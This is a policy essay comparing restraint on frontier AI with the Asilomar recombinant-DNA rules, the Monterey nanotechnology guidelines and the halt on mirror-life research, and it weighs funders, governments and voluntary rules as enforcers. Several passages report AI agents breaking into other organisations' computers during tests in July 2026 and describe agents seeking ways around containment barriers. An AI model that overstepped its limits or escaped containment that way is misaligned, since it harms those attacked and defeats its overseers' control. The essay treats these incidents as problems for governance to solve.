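In Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a columnist for the Indian newspaper compared AI with mirror life. In December 2024 scientists published a paper in *Science* urging colleagues never to create such organisms, because immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not work against them. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of the leaders of a large research project on mirror cells. The columnist lists five conditions that made the restraint hold:

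- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No government had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

AI in 2026 met none of the first four conditions. Companies that had paused some training partly met the fifth, though none had abandoned its models. The columnist suspects that scientists might still be pursuing mirror life if any one condition had been missing, but a single case cannot establish that. The 1974 moratorium held even though biologists disagreed about the danger and a patent application was on its way. Perhaps a short pause needs fewer of these conditions than a permanent one. The restraint on mirror life is also recent, and nobody has yet come close enough to making a mirror organism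 to test it severely.

*Moratorias a la ciencia*, an October column in the Spanish newspaper *El Español*, welcomed the pause proposed by Amodei, Altman and Musk but contrasted them with the people behind the 1975 conference, who were the National Academy of Sciences and scientists who understood the biology. The columnist wrote that the warnings about AI came from extremely rich businessmen, about techniques that only their own companies knew and controlled, and that business and geopolitics now dominated the technology's development. The columnist also repeated the economist Paul Krugman's suspicion that Altman and Musk might have changed their minds because they expected the Democrats to win control of the House of Representatives.

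The contrast is useful because outsiders in 1975 could judge the biologists' fears for themselves, while people outside the AI companies depend much more on what the companies choose to disclose. The biologists' methods were in journals, and microbiologists who did no cloning could say whether *E. coli* would survive. But the contrast oversimplifies the history. Boyer and Cohen had mastered the technique they helped to restrict, and Bengio and thousands of others had asked for a pause in AI more than three years before Amodei's essay.

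The essayist in the *Observer* thought the better model was the review board that Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up in 1976. Its members included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they let recombinant DNA research continue with safeguards much like those from Asilomar. The essayist wanted citizens' assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries. Ireland had used such assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, and Taiwan had used digital platforms to involve the public in technology policy.

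If the residents ended up with nearly the same rules as the scientists, their main contribution was probably public consent, which the scientists could not have supplied themselves. The essayist also claims that clear rules drew biotechnology companies to Cambridge and made the area around MIT a centre of the industry. Clear rules may well have reassured investors, but companies would have had good reason to settle near Harvard and MIT under many other sets of rules.

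## Which lessons from the two meetings apply to AI?

Katja Grace wrote her 2015 study of Asilomar to find out whether work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. She had talked with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about what made that work look unlikely to succeed, and then looked for the same handicaps in the biologists' case. Grace chose six:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
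- Few highly regarded scientists are concerned about it.
- The prediction rests on complicated reasoning.
- The precautions are useful only if the danger is real.
- People get little feedback on whether their precautions help.
- People begin to act fifteen years or more before they expect the danger.

The Asilomar biologists faced most of the difficulties that AI safety researchers face. Recombinant organisms were new, though less strange than the prospects that AI researchers discussed, such as government by machines. Nobody could work out the risk from past trends, and learning by letting dangerous germs escape was too risky. If the danger was not real, the precautions had little benefit beyond better laboratory habits. But eminent biologists led the response, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. The biggest difference was timing. Grace called the biologists' risks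 "overwhelmingly immediate", while most AI safety work concerned dangers that people expected in fifteen years or more.

Both differences have since narrowed. In July 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and the heads of leading AI companies have joined academic researchers in calling for restraint. The break-ins were much less serious than the catastrophes that worried people in 2015, and someone who thought those were decades off could reasonably still think so. But rules for testing AI agents now apply to work companies are already doing, as rules for cloning did in 1975.

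AI developers may also get more feedback than Grace expected. She gave the example of an ocean current that climate change might stop. If scientists know that carbon dioxide drives the risk, they can measure it instead of waiting for the current to fail. A company could similarly count escapes from tests and see whether new barriers reduce the number. The count would mislead if more capable systems learned to escape unnoticed, or if the worst accidents had some other cause.

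Grace discussed competition separately from her six features, among the circumstances that had helped the biologists. Their field was small and at first had little commercial money in it. She cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that scientists would now find a voluntary agreement harder to reach because competition and commercial pressure had grown. Biologists have since made such an agreement about mirror life.

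### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. None exists, but scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

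In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their first concern was the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. To mount a full response, immune cells must cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply.

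Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

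They also rejected the safeguard that had reassured people at both Asilomar and Monterey, which was to make the organism depend on a nutrient it would not get outside the lab. Mirror bacteria might evolve out of that dependence, and someone who had a safe strain could remove the safeguard fairly easily. George Church, whose tests had shown that the old disabled strains could survive on the remains of wild ones, was a co-author.

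Others had warned of the danger long before. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and that their makers should consider this before starting. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that planned to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. That year the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the research included mirror life because someone in the foundation's biosecurity group had suggested looking into it. Esvelt signed the 2024 warning, as did Kate Adamala, who according to Common Dreams had changed direction in 2023 after studying the risks.

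### Has the halt held?

In May 2026 the columnist in Mint wrote that the moratorium had held so far. The best evidence comes from the scientists who asked for it. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health in the first half of 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. According to Ireland, the authors still believed in February 2026 that nobody was pursuing it. They know the field well, but they might not hear of secret work.

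"Moratorium" is too strong a word for what exists. Ireland found no sign of a formal one, although a UNESCO bioethics committee had recommended it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a 2026 RAND study, also mentions a possible exception, laboratories that have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. It does not name the laboratories or date their statements, so these may be the projects that have since ended.

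The evidence supports some of the columnist's five conditions for the halt better than others. One was that the field agreed the harm would be uncontainable, but the authors claimed only that they could not rule it out. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones. At a Washington workshop in September 2025, one speaker said that views on the threat varied and that significant evidence was missing, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The agreement is about what to do in the meantime. Nearly 100 people signed a statement after the 2025 Asilomar meeting saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

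The columnist seems right that no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, but there is commercial interest in related work. Mirror molecules can make long-lasting drugs, and Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, according to BBC Science Focus. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who also co-wrote the warning, says he can imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that is "completely safe".

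The community was small in the sense that few people had set out to make a mirror organism. Many more people around the world are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, and their success would give the makers of a mirror cell the method they lack. The United States, China and the European Union had all funded research towards mirror biological systems, but they treated it as science and not as a race. Those projects have since shrunk or ended.

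Some pioneers gave up their own work. But Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, a leading researcher on mirror molecules, did not co-write the warning. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he is working to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the structure in which a cell makes its proteins. In his *Nature* commentary *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) wrote that scientists urgently needed to bridge their differing views.

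The columnist's list leaves out how little biologists lost by giving up mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues pointed out that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so medicine would lose little if nobody ever built one. Drexler had made a similar point about nanotechnology in 2004, arguing that factories did not need free-living replicators. But the useful and the feared recombinant DNA experiments used the same technique, so the biologists at Asilomar allowed most of the work under containment and banned only a little.

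AI is closer to recombinant DNA in this respect. A model that can find and fix a security hole in software can also help someone break in. The columnist adds that AI now speeds up biology, immunology and ecology, the fields that produced the mirror-life warning, so a broad pause would slow them too. He thinks the mirror-life approach might suit a few narrow uses, such as AI that helps design organisms on its own.

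### Four cases side by side

The table sets the two older cases beside mirror life and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Nanotechnology, 1999 | Mirror life, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work under way | Yes, with two types of experiment on hold | None on replicators | On molecules; none known on organisms | Yes, with some training paused |
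| Would-be builders present | Most of the participants | Designers only | Several authors of the warning | Heads of the main American companies |
| Common funder | The NIH | None | A few public funders | None |
| Commercial money | A little | One company | In mirror molecules only | Dominant |
| Number of actors | Many laboratories | None building | A handful of groups | About a dozen companies |
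| State rivalry | In secret weapons work | A worry for later | Little so far | Strong |
| Visible compliance | Partial | Nothing to observe | Partial | Poor |

Mirror life is at a stage between cloning in 1975, which was already under way, and replicators in 1999, which nobody was building. Chemists now make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, but nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. AI companies are already training and selling models, and the pauses of 2026 covered only part of that work.

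The biologists at Asilomar were mostly writing rules for themselves, while the Monterey workshop had only designers such as Drexler and Ralph Merkle. Some of the scientists who signed the mirror-life warning had considered creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. The heads of six American companies signed the White House accord on AI, so AI's builders have taken part too.

Only the biologists had a dominant funder, the NIH. Few companies had a stake in either of the older cases. Mirror research depends on public funders in several countries. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, and the *Mint* columnist notes that the leading ones were already worth tens of billions when the 2023 letter appeared.

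He also counts the size of the AI community against it. There are many AI researchers, but only a few organisations can train the most capable models. The dozen companies with published safety frameworks could in principle agree more easily than the hundreds of laboratories that took up cloning. The obstacle is that each company would lose so much by stopping alone.

Rivalry between states affected recombinant DNA and nanotechnology mainly through weapons. Researchers in both China and the United States helped write the 2024 warning about mirror life. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, have made AI part of their national strategies.

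Outsiders could catch some breaches of the recombinant DNA rules, but they had nothing to monitor under a rule about replicators. They can see some mirror-life research through papers and grants, and in November 2026 *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection would help only if an organism already existed, and by then, according to the RAND study, prevention might be impossible. In AI, outsiders depend largely on what companies disclose.

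### Who could play the NIH's part?

The biologists' experience suggests looking to funders to enforce limits on research, and mirror life gives this idea some support. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A few funders can be enough to enforce a limit if researchers have no other source of money.

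The NIH had other advantages too. It did not need the research to make a profit, its staff could judge the science, and it could withdraw support without waiting for an accident. No candidate for a similar role in AI has all of them.

Investors could write safety terms into their contracts, much as the NIH did with its memorandum of agreement. But many investors compete for a share of the leading companies, so a developer that disliked one investor's terms could take another's money. Investors also lose money when a product is late. They may be more useful if they demand information, which costs a company less than stopping work.

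Chip makers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, supply something that every AI developer needs. A supplier can refuse to deliver before anyone does harm, whoever is paying. In biology, Adamala and colleagues similarly suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, from October 2026, called for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. But a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses more easily than what the customer is doing with it, and Google both sells computing and develops models. Chip makers and cloud companies also earn more when developers train larger models, so they have little reason to impose limits unless a government requires it.

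The Monterey drafters had placed some hope in insurers, who can price accidents that can be traced and that happen often enough to be counted. A break-in by an AI agent has a victim, a cost and a company responsible, so premiums might push developers towards safer tests. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe, and nobody would be able to adjust the premium afterwards.

Governments come closest to the NIH's position. They can bind every developer in their territory by law, and they buy AI systems, so they could attach safety rules to their contracts as the NIH attached them to its grants. But a government that wants to win an AI race may not want to enforce limits on its own companies, and it has little power over companies abroad.

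People working on mirror life are trying to prevent this problem. The four chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, who serve as individuals, include Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, and Chenli Liu, who heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The RAND study likewise advises the United States to engage China, because a group made up only of allies might provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. The same reasoning applies to AI, but the AI race has already started, so each government has more to give up by agreeing.

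### Which work should stop?

The mirror-life group was nearly as exact as Berg's committee about what should stop. They wanted no one to make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins that would be enough to build a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules for research and drugs, and wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

Even so, scientists disagree about the steps in between. Ellington, who doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive, said at the Washington workshop that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could open a path to a system that copies itself. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would also prefer that nobody made one, but told Ireland he could accept its creation if nobody put it into a cell. Supporters want to use mirror ribosomes to manufacture mirror proteins.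 James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports these discussions, asked at the workshop for unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence.

This lesson counts against limiting AI models by their expected power. A rule about what the developer does would be easier to follow. It might forbid training an agent to hack until an outside reviewer has tried to break out of the agent's closed system. The developer would know in advance whether the rule applied, and a reviewer could check whether the developer had followed it. Such a rule would have been relevant to the break-ins of July 2026. It would do little about an ability that appears unexpectedly in ordinary training, so developers would still need tests and an agreed response to bad results.

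### Whom to let in

Outsiders played two roles in the older cases. Some noticed a danger that the researchers had missed or played down, as Robert Pollack did in 1971. Staff at a foundation, who were not trying to make a mirror cell, similarly contributed to the mirror-life inquiry. Other outsiders gave or withheld public consent, as the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976.

The mirror-life scientists started with a wider group than Berg's committee, including immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. They have since widened the discussion further. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported discussions in 2026 at a forum of national ethics councils and planned a meeting with Africa's science academies, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). But an earlier meeting restricted its agenda in one of the ways Asilomar had. *A New Social Compact to Grapple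 with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that it concentrated on how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside the science, and left aside whether anyone should ever do the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent reviewers work inside them. Reviewers can find mistakes, but they cannot consent on the public's behalf, and they depend on the company for access. Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists with concerns should find common cause with the public before companies enter the field. Mirror biologists still have time to follow that advice. In AI, companies are already involved, so a public body would have to guarantee the reviewers' access and their right to publish.

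### The trouble with early rules

The Monterey drafters wrote their most detailed rules for a machine that manufacturers did not end up needing. The mirror-life warning came almost as early, and Ellington was not convinced that anyone should raise an alarm so far in advance. James Lewis had likewise expected no serious discussion of a technology that most people thought remote.

Mirror life suggests that he was too strict. Experts took it seriously at least ten years ahead, perhaps because they accepted that someone could build it and could see colleagues making the parts. The warning is also less likely to focus on the wrong design, because it applies to any organism made of mirror molecules, however it is made. The scientists who issued it also asked for regular reviews in case new ways of making one appeared. The weakest part of the warning is its claim about the danger, which scientists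 can test without making a mirror organism. Fady's centre has listed experiments that would do this, including tests of whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror molecules.

Early AI rules also targeted something other than the first serious trouble. The 2023 letter based its limit on a model's power, but the break-ins of 2026 happened in tests that companies had not sealed off properly. Containment, the biologists' main answer, may also be the wrong design for AI. Unlike a bacterium, an AI agent with a task to finish may look for a way around a barrier. Lewis wrote that for some future self-copying factories, the question would be how the intelligence controlling them behaved, and that controls on the copying machinery would distract people from that question. This describes the problem with AI agents better than anything in the Asilomar statement. Developers need barriers, but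 they also need to know what an agent will try to do when it finds a gap in one.

Monterey also showed that rules remain advice until someone adopts them, and the two warnings about mirror life fit that lesson. The 1992 warning appeared in the same journal as the 2024 one, yet a major funder later paid for the work it had warned about. By 2024 scientists were closer to making a mirror cell, a 299-page technical report supported the warning, and some of the scientists issuing it had hoped to build such a cell themselves. Funders then refused to support the work. It is impossible to say which of these changes mattered most, but only the funders' refusal could restrain a researcher who disagreed.

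AI developers have the opposite problem. They wrote their own rules and so adopted them at once, but they can also change those rules when they become burdensome. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause.

### Is self-governance enough?

The mirror-life scientists do not trust self-restraint alone, even in their own field. Two writers in *Think Global Health* said that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because nobody could stop a determined person once the technique existed. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first expected self-regulation of mirror life to suffice, but that many experts decided existing controls were too weak after she took them through plausible scenarios. The case for self-restraint is much stronger in mirror-life research than in AI, because the scientists have few competitors and little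 money at stake. If voluntary rules cannot be trusted there, it is hard to see why they would hold among companies that lose customers by waiting.

Voluntary rules can still prepare the way for binding ones, as the biologists' statement did for the NIH and companies' safety frameworks have begun to do in AI. Legislators need to know which tests work and which precautions developers can carry out, and companies learn this by trying them. The *Mint* columnist, who thinks a mirror-life-style halt is impossible for AI, wants governments to learn to evaluate models and to require openness after release. Companies' voluntary work could supply much of what governments would need to do this.

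These two arguments are compatible if legislation passes in time, but a voluntary scheme can make legislation seem unnecessary. Biologists used their rules to argue against legislation in the late 1970s, and the public was lucky that the hazard was small and that the NIH already had leverage over most laboratories as their funder. AI has no such funder. Companies that offer their frameworks as a first draft of the law should be willing to let legislators add penalties, and their lobbying will be better evidence of that willingness than their stated principles.
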